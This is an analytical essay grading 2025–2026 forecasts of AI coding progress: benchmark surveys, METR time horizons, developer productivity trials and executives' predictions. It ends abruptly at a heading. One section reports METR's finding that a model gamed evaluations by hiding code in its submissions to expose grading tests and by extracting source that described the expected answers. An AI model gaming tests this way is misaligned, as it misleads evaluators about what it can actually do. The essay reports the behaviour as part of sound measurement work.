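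A forecast's score depends on which predictions the percentage leaves out. In *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), an outside grader sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions and counted 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Another 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 weren't yet testable. The grader reported a score of 51%, based on all 53 predictions. Leaving out the untestable ones would have given 61%, and leaving out the emerging ones as well would have given 87%. All three figures are accurate, so an honest grader has to show the count in each category, as this one did.

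Good graders also explain substitutions. *AI 2027* made predictions about the computer-task benchmark OSWorld, which its maintainers later replaced with a corrected version. *Checking in on AI-2027* uses the new version and reports that one model's score rose from 28% to 36% under it while another's fell from 38% to 31%. Readers who disagree with the choice can see roughly how much it matters.

It is a particularly good sign when graders say in advance what evidence would change their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted general AI by 2027. It marks three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. Forecasters could do the same for their own open predictions. Brooks, for instance, could write down now what a taxi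 service would have to do without human help for him to give up his date of 2032.

Finally, a trustworthy self-assessment includes unflattering information that only the forecaster could have supplied. Few readers would have known that the time-horizon curve was drawn wrongly if the AI Futures Project hadn't said so. Forecasters who report only the misses everybody noticed may be honest, but they give readers little evidence of it.

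## How forecasts of coding benchmarks and task length turned out

Forecasters are hard to compare when they choose and grade their own predictions. In the survey that Cotra entered in December 2024, several hundred people answered the same questions and the organisers judged the outcomes, which makes the forecasts easier to compare. The group Sage ran the survey through its website, AI Digest. About half of the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research, including three that test coding.

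### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through posts on X and its newsletter, and had 421 after filtering the data. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that Cotra, Greenblatt and other well-known researchers shared their forecasts, so some of their followers may have taken part. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents claimed some experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction.

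This group overestimated progress on only one of four tests, three of coding and one of computer use, even though its members were mostly junior and expected fast progress.

| Benchmark | Best score when people answered | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real Python issues) | 55.0%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60, or 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
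| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

The size of an error is a poor guide to forecasting skill here. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low, but a forecast of no progress would have been 47 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was 7 points too high, while repeating o3's 71.7% would have been 9 points too low. The respondents therefore beat the no-progress baseline easily on Cybench, their worst question, but only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified.

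#### Why SWE-bench Verified came in lower

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, so their reasons are weak evidence of what the several hundred others thought. Some who expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that its tasks suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others pointed out that AI companies train models specifically to do well on it. Still others argued that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the scale, and so made forecasts near 90%.

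Epoch AI thought all of this was broadly right and was puzzled that scores hadn't got closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty questions explained this, since earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10%, and at least one model had solved 87% of the problems at some point in Epoch AI's runs.

About a month later, OpenAI published an audit that makes faulty questions a much better explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. An agent that failed only those 82 would score about 84%, three points above the actual result.

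OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original developers' fix could pass a test that rejects every other correct fix. This could explain how models have, at one time or another, solved 87% of the problems despite such tests.

Respondents also disagreed about what the best score was at the time. AI Digest didn't count o3's 71.7% because it was the best of five attempts, and a human engineer can't normally check five answers against the hidden tests. Under its rules, the best score rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024 and to 70% by the following spring. Some respondents started from 72% anyway, and others started from 55% because the organisers updated the reference figure only several weeks after the survey opened.

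#### Why the other scores came in higher

The organisers gave respondents a starting score of 35% for Cybench, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If respondents had predicted the same 27-point gain from 45%, their median forecast would have been 72%, and the error would have been half as large.

Some also thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a test of hacking ability, since this might attract scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up, as Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence. The full benchmark has 40 tasks, so the score would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on whether the model solved the missing one.

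For OSWorld, people with low forecasts argued that the tasks required AI to interpret images of a screen, which language models did badly. But agents can do much of OSWorld by typing commands, without looking at the screen. The benchmark's maintainers also altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web, so the 72.6% is a score on a noticeably different test from the one people had forecast.

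The median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and 1 matches a strong solution by human experts. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, which is the average of the estimated maximum scores for the seven problems. Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered the maximum. These forecasts didn't affect the median, but a quick check of the maximum would have prevented them.

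#### An announcement in the middle of the survey

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The announcement had the largest effect on FrontierMath, where OpenAI's claim raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of all forecasts for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

The combined forecast was close to the result because it happened to fall between the median from before the announcement, which was around 30 points too low, and the median from after it, which was around 10 points too high. If the survey had closed before Christmas, people would now cite FrontierMath as an example of forecasters badly underestimating AI.

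#### Ranges

Respondents could also give an 80% range for each answer, but fewer than half did. The true value fell inside 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. These average 81% across the five benchmarks, so the ranges were about the right width overall. Carlini's readers, who answered similar questions at about the same time, gave ranges that were far too narrow.

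The better result may be partly luck, because the 684 ranges were tested against only five outcomes, one per question. People who gave an optional range may also have been more careful than those who didn't. Epoch AI's coverage figure for OSWorld appears in a post first written when the outcome stood at 66.3%, so the coverage may have changed since.

### A forecast made with a fitted curve

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues also forecast three of these benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Their formula predicted a model's score from its release date in two steps, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

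They first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time:

rating = c × release date + d

They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × rating + b)))

To forecast January 2026, they put that date into the first equation and the resulting rating into the second. The intermediate step helps partly because nearly every important model has a rating, while many have no published score on a given coding benchmark. The first equation uses only the best models at each date, but the second can use weaker models too.

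Pimpale and colleagues compared this method with five others on past data. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the best models in the next group. They did this for six general benchmarks, none of which tested coding agents. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

| Way of predicting the score | From release date | From computing used in training |
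|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through a combined score on other benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The combined score worked slightly better, but the group chose the Arena rating because it was available for more of the leading models. These tests covered short periods, some of only two months. The group was about to forecast nearly a year ahead, so its errors would probably be larger than the typical errors in the table.

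They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, because the scaffold matters so much. With their own simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33%, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%. The forecast for January 2026 was 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best public ones. (The paper's list of contributions gives 55% and 85%.)

The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high, nearly the same error as the survey's. On Cybench the higher forecast was 66%, four points closer than the survey's but 16 points too low. The formula did much worse on RE-Bench, where it gave 0.73 and the outcome was 1.13. The researchers had RE-Bench scores for only eight models, and METR, which supplied them, hadn't put much effort into getting the best performance from each.

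Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might all be too low, because they had fitted the formula mostly to models from before OpenAI's o1, which gained a lot by using more computing power on each answer. This probably explains why the forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. It used a curve that allowed for a perfect score, but if a sixth of the problems have faulty tests, scores should start levelling off well before that.

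A two-equation formula using public data did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as the median forecast of several hundred people. Both relied on the same run of scores from 2024, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other benchmark. The scenario *AI 2027* was also too high on SWE-bench Verified.

### METR's trend in task length

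Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so any forecast of steady progress on a benchmark eventually fails. METR's time horizon has no such limit in principle, so it suits longer forecasts. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if this trend continued and carried over to real software work, within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

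Many readers thought the study confirmed that AI would replace most workers within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study had little bearing on that prediction and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

Progress since then has been faster than the seven-month trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 3.3 hours by February 2026, when METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval was very wide, but even its lower end was above five hours. The old trend would have reached 8 hours by November 2026, whereas press reports on METR's latest update describe tasks of about a 40-hour working week. Doubling every four months would have given 38 hours.

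In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin dates the faster doubling from about mid-2024. He attributes much of the progress in coding to training that has models attempt problems a computer can check and reinforces whatever led to success. Coding suits this method well. Companies also focused on coding because programmers are expensive and better coding agents help with the companies' own research.

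Because the pace changed, some accounts misstate the original forecast. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but that rate came later. A reader who relied on this would conclude that METR had been right all along. Graders should take the growth rate from the 2025 paper.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this type of training made up a sizable share of the computing power companies use. There is no sign of a slowdown yet. Faisal, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's November update, which is also tenfold a year.

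If that rate holds, a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would grow to a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. METR's five-year forecast would then come true more than two years early. The forecast is still unresolved, and a few quarters of slow progress could delay that date considerably, but for METR's type of task the forecast now looks too conservative. Whether these horizons carry over to ordinary software work is a separate part of the forecast and much harder to settle.

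### Cotra's 24 hours

When Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, the best reported time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. She extended the long-run trend, which gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She then raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up recently, though that wasn't clear.

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared within a month. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra said she didn't take METR's 12-hour estimate for it literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. She gave more weight to the underlying results. METR's collection had 19 software engineering tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents elsewhere had built an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, each of which would take one person weeks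 or months.

With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of it. Her new guess was that the task length at which agents succeed half the time would be more than 100 hours.

She may have overcorrected in March. If METR's November update means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and her March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The outcome would fall almost exactly at the 80th percentile of her January forecast, a respectable result for a forecast she had called much too conservative.

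This comparison is provisional because the press reports don't give the success rate behind "a work week". METR's new collection also contains more open-ended tasks, while Cotra's March guess was about the kind of software tasks in the old collection. The same agents might have a longer horizon on those software tasks.

The two forecasts also resolve differently. In January she predicted the longest horizon that METR would have *reported* by 31 December, which anyone can look up. In March she guessed what the horizon would be if METR could measure it, and she doubted that METR could.

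Part of Cotra's doubt was about the measure itself. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to split among several people, but a month-long project can usually be divided, and a year-long one nearly always can. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, and other agents can divide up the work and keep good records, together they might make progress on projects of any size. The measured horizon would then rise sharply even if what a single agent can do changed little. She didn't expect this to work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

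A colleague of hers therefore suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. The two times have been close on METR's tasks so far, but they could differ greatly on longer projects. Forecasters who write about horizons of weeks or months should say which one they mean.

### The expert panel's coding forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked its large panel of AI experts to forecast the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3 hours 24 minutes. The best figure had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. Growing by another 18 minutes would take about 16 days if the time horizon doubled every four months, or four weeks at the old rate of every seven months. The forecast isn't due until 31 December, but it was almost certainly too low.

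The panel's 3.4 hours, for an 80% horizon, can't be compared directly with Cotra's 24 hours, for a 50% horizon. METR's original figures for GPT-5 allow a rough conversion. They were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a ratio of about 5.5. If the same ratio applied at the end of 2026, the panel's median would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 19 hours. That is close to what Cotra got from the long-run trend before she adjusted it upwards, so the panel's median was roughly what someone would get by assuming that the acceleration since 2024 wouldn't last.

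The panel underestimated progress by more on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems grouped by difficulty. The panel's median forecast for the best AI score on the hard problems was 14%, but the actual best score was 33%.

Contest problems are even easier for a computer to check than ordinary software tasks, so this miss fits Wiblin's account of where AI improves fastest. But experts have also been too optimistic about coding. The AI Digest respondents, Pimpale and colleagues and *AI 2027* all forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified that were too high. These forecasts were less accurate when a flaw in the test limited scores than when they depended on how fast models would improve. The panel, in contrast, underestimated how fast models would improve on measures where scores could still rise well above the current best.

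### When the measure fails before the deadline

OpenAI concluded from its audit in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. Further gains in scores may come partly from models having memorized the original fixes. A forecast that scores would reach 90% by some date could therefore come true without a matching improvement in coding ability.

When a benchmark turns out to be flawed, it is better to resolve the original forecast by its wording, attach a note about the flaw, and make a new forecast for a newer test. The original forecast can't be moved to a harder test, because predicting a score of 90% there is a different claim from predicting 90% on an easy one. SWE-bench Pro is a newer test with longer and harder problems of the same general kind, but OpenAI audited that benchmark in 2026 as well.

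Time horizons failed in another way, because METR ran short of hard tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that an agent can do and some that it can't. Of the 228 tasks in the collection it used until November, only five would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. One more success on those five tasks raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points, which is why METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. David Rein of METR had already written about the Opus 4.6 estimate, in a post quoted by Lee, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

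Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, got a figure of "at least 16 hours" for this reason. That lower bound would have resolved a forecast that the horizon would pass 8 hours, but we can't tell from it whether the true figure was above or below Cotra's 24 hours.

#### A result that depends on how the grader treats cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

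*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the three time horizons that METR calculated. The last column compares them with Cotra's forecasts.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | Comparison with Cotra's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | below her January 20th percentile of 15 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours | above her January 80th percentile of 40 hours |
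| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | far above even her March guess |

One model's results on one set of tasks could therefore have made Cotra look much too optimistic or much too pessimistic. METR said none of these numbers was a robust measurement, so a grader should leave out all three, even though the phrase "longest reported" might seem to include the largest.

METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense, since a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the rule may understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. Someone writing a forecast about time horizons can avoid this dispute by adding a clause such as "counting detected cheating as failure".

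METR has since relied less on a single number. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. These tasks may better show whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but five separate results are harder to compare with a forecast made in January.

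Another way to guard against a failing measure is to forecast an index that combines many tests. Cotra also predicted that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which then combined 37 benchmarks, would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI can add new benchmarks to the index as models approach the maximum score on old ones, so no single flawed test would ruin the forecast. But few readers know what a score of 169 means, so Cotra translated it into roughly 85% on the original FrontierMath problems.

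### Settling the forecasts that are still open

METR's update of 20 November makes several of these forecasts easier to resolve because it includes much longer tasks than the old collection. Kinniment and colleagues based the update on public models, so a stronger model inside a company wouldn't count until METR reported on it. The table shows how a grader could settle each open forecast and where it stood in late November 2026.

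| Forecast | Due | What could settle it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January: median of 24 hours for the longest reported 50% horizon | 31 December 2026 | The highest central estimate that METR has published and hasn't disowned | Median probably too low |
| Cotra, March: over 100 hours on METR's type of task | End of 2026 | A METR estimate whose whole confidence interval lies above or below 100 hours | Open, and may never have a clear answer |
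| Expert panel: 3.4 hours for the best 80% horizon | End of 2026 | METR's best published 80% horizon | Median almost certainly too low |
| Kwa and colleagues: many month-long software tasks | Early 2030 | A 50% horizon of about 167 hours, then evidence from real projects | Open, but ahead of schedule |
| Pimpale and colleagues: 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold | January 2026 | Running their published scaffold on the best models of that date | Past its date; needs a matching test |
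| Pimpale and colleagues: 90% on Cybench | December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029 | The date of the first unguided score of 90% on all 40 tasks | 82% at the end of 2025 |

Pimpale and colleagues also expected SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. A grader could use the date when an agent first scores 90% with a single attempt at each of the 500 problems. Given the audit, it would be sensible to also report a score that excludes the problems with faulty tests. If an agent reached 90% only by passing tests that reject correct work, the forecast would be right about the score, but the score would be weak evidence of coding ability.

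The code for the forecast with the simple scaffold is public and specifies the test closely. The agent gets a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and it has to stop after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Somebody could still run the test on the models available in January 2026, as long as their developers keep offering them. Companies regularly withdraw old models, so this forecast could become impossible to resolve even though its wording is clear.

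AI Digest and the AI Futures Project also ran a survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and AI's effect on researchers' speed. It closed on 25 January. Because the questions cover the whole year, the organisers can't settle them before January 2027.

The results should be easier to interpret than those for 2025, because no announcement as large as o3 came partway through the survey. METR released its enlarged task collection four days after the deadline, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and OpenAI published its audit on 23 February. All the respondents therefore forecast without this information, as Cotra had in her January post. The organisers will have to decide how to treat any measure that has changed since, and they could help future graders by publishing the result under both the old and new versions.

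## How forecasts about coding agents at work turned out

Forecasts about coding agents at work are harder to settle than forecasts of benchmark scores, because nobody can observe how long a developer's task would have taken without AI. The best-controlled evidence comes from an experiment that METR ran with experienced programmers in the first half of 2025. METR also asked economists, AI researchers and the programmers themselves to forecast the result. On average, all three groups predicted that AI would speed up the work, but it slowed the programmers down.

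### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, that would take up to about two hours each, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.

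When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own hours, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers defined each task before the coin flip. This matters because in a study that counts lines of code or finished tasks, longer code or work split into smaller pieces can look like higher productivity. Developers in this trial wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, but the extra code couldn't make AI look useful because METR measured only the time they took.

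Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The last column of the table below shows each change as a speed-up.

| Who | Change in time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| The developers, before each task | −24% | 1.32 |
| The developers, after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
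| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

METR described the study's design and the projects to the experts, told them how many of the developers had used AI tools before, and offered them up to $50 or $100 depending on how accurate their forecasts were. The experts may have relied on earlier experiments with artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues cite two, which found speed-ups of 56% and 21%. The average, 38.5%, is almost exactly what both groups of experts forecast, though this may be a coincidence.

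The developers' error is more worrying, because they still believed after the study that AI had saved them time. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea which tasks were long. But a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

The trial's result is a good reason to distrust self-reported speed-ups, including the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff described to METR in 2026, but not to ignore them. The developers in the trial overestimated their speed-up by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80), and correcting for an error of that size would still leave Anthropic's staff about eight times as productive.

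### What the slowdown applied to

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so probably used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex, AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it wrote.

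There is little evidence for the common objection that the developers slowed down because they didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those developers slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Much longer practice might still have helped.

A participant raised a stronger objection in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The participant had avoided submitting tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to do without AI, in case the coin flip ruled AI out. Large, open-ended new projects, where AI might have helped more, also stayed out of the study because they were hard to describe as neat tasks. The participant could believe that AI had been a hindrance a few months earlier, but thought that newer models needed much less guidance and that citing the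 result three months later would be a mistake.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from their result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or future models. So the trial showed that the forecasters were wrong about these 16 developers in early 2025, but it was weak evidence against forecasts about programmers in general and even weaker evidence against forecasts for 2026.

### The follow-up, and developers who refused to work without AI

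METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). AI was probably no longer slowing the returning developers down, but both intervals include zero.

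METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. To see how much this could matter, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total time by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the study, the measured effect is zero.

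There were smaller problems too. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers considered. Its overall estimate was 20%, under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI in order to test how large the selection problem might be. That estimate is close to what the developers had forecast for early 2025, but because of those assumptions it doesn't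 show that their forecast came true a few months later.

Forecasts of the next trial's result should allow for the possibility that the trial can't be run properly. METR has considered running shorter experiments with higher pay, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part.

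Surveys are much easier to run. When METR (2026) prepared one in May, it asked separately how much faster AI made people and how much more value they produced. The distinction is useful because developers with agents also choose different work. Someone who builds three internal tools that nobody would otherwise have built may have saved hundreds of hours by the first measure but produced very little value. METR still considers surveys a flawed complement to other evidence because respondents struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

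### More code, but not as many more releases

Using company records doesn't require persuading people to give up AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer each month. (A pull request is a set of changes a developer proposes to a shared codebase.) This was a goal, not a forecast, but it had a clearer threshold and deadline than most forecasts about AI.

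*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Estimates of how much AI contributed to this depend on the comparison used.

| Way of measuring the increase | Result in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure | 2.31 times |
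| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 times |
| Change within each developer linked to AI | 1.72 times |
| The same, after removing changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46 times |

He and colleagues treat the last figure as their main estimate. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and estimated what would have happened anyway from coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Two stricter methods gave average increases of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time. They may be right, but nobody assigned developers to AI at random, and the most productive ones might have used it more.

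Engineers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. But none of these checks measures whether the extra code was worth writing.

Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the second figure isn't clearly different from zero. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so it's hard to separate the effect of age from the effect of technology. METR's first trial used projects that were ten years old on average, so the kind of code may explain part of the apparent conflict between the two studies.

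The extra code had to go through review, where another developer checks a change before it enters the product. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but that measure misses many defects and is a weak guide to how easy the code will be to maintain.

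Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 a month per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company did not limit use and encouraged engineers to experiment, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average.

A broader study by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. With a 180% increase, developers were doing about twice as much coding for each release as before (2.8 / 1.3).

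Some of the additional activity may be preparation for releases that haven't happened yet, and some may improve quality without producing more releases. Faster coding also doesn't shorten the time spent on review, testing and deciding what to build. A forecast that AI would double software output by mid-2026 could therefore be right if output is measured in pull requests but wrong if it is measured in releases.

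### Dated claims about agents

Few public claims about coding agents have as clear a measure as that company's target. The next table lists six well-known statements and their status in late November 2026. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla.

| Speaker and date | Statement | Due | What happened | Verdict |
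|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | "Probably in 2025", Meta and others would have an AI that could be "a sort of midlevel engineer" | End of 2025 | The best published 50% time horizon was about five hours | False if it had to do the whole job; arguable if it only had to write code |
| Altman, January 2025 | "We may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Many programmers used agents; the effect on finished products was less clear | First part true for coding; second part unclear |
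| Altman, February 2025 | An OpenAI model might become "number one" in competitive programming | End of 2025 | OpenAI reported a perfect score on the problems of a leading university contest | Arguably true |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Fixing agents' shortcomings would take "about a decade" | About October 2035 | He has since handed most of his own coding to agents | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A goal of an "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI announced in September that it had reached the goal | Met by OpenAI's own measurements |
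| Amodei, January 2026 | AI might be 6 to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | AI writes most code at some companies but still needs help with much of the work | Not shown at six months; open at twelve |

#### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg's "probably" implies a probability above 50%, so he should lose some credit if the prediction was false. Whether it was false depends on what "a sort of midlevel engineer" means. People in that job take on projects that last for weeks, ask colleagues what they need and fix what breaks later. No agent in 2025 came close to doing all of that. But Zuckerberg described an engineer "that can write code", and a generous listener might have expected only code as good as a midlevel engineer's.

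The first reading seems better, because he compared the AI to an employee. In July 2026 he said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. This fits the view that he had been too optimistic, but it doesn't settle whether the 2025 prediction was right, since he may have had other kinds of agents in mind. Admissions like this also make an executive's later forecasts more useful.

#### Altman's agents and programming contests

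Altman's first claim is hard to get wrong because he said only that it "may" happen. The part about agents joining the workforce came true for programming on most readings. Willison (2025) notes in *2025*, his review of the year, that Anthropic credited Claude Code with annualised revenue of $1 billion by early December, and companies don't usually spend that much on a product they aren't using for real work. It is much less certain that agents had materially changed companies' output by then. The company that He and colleagues studied was an unusually keen adopter, and even it didn't double its pull requests until the following April.

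His claim about contests had a clearer threshold, but it was about his company's estimate of how its models would rank against human competitors. In September 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Collegiate Programming Contest. OpenAI said its system had solved all 12 problems, which no human team managed. That would have put it first, though a result in one contest isn't equivalent to a ranking based on many.

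The two claims also show that contest results are weak evidence about performance at work. A contest problem comes with a complete description and an automatic test, unlike many tasks at work. If graders had checked only Altman's second claim, his record on coding agents in 2025 would look better than it was.

#### Karpathy's decade

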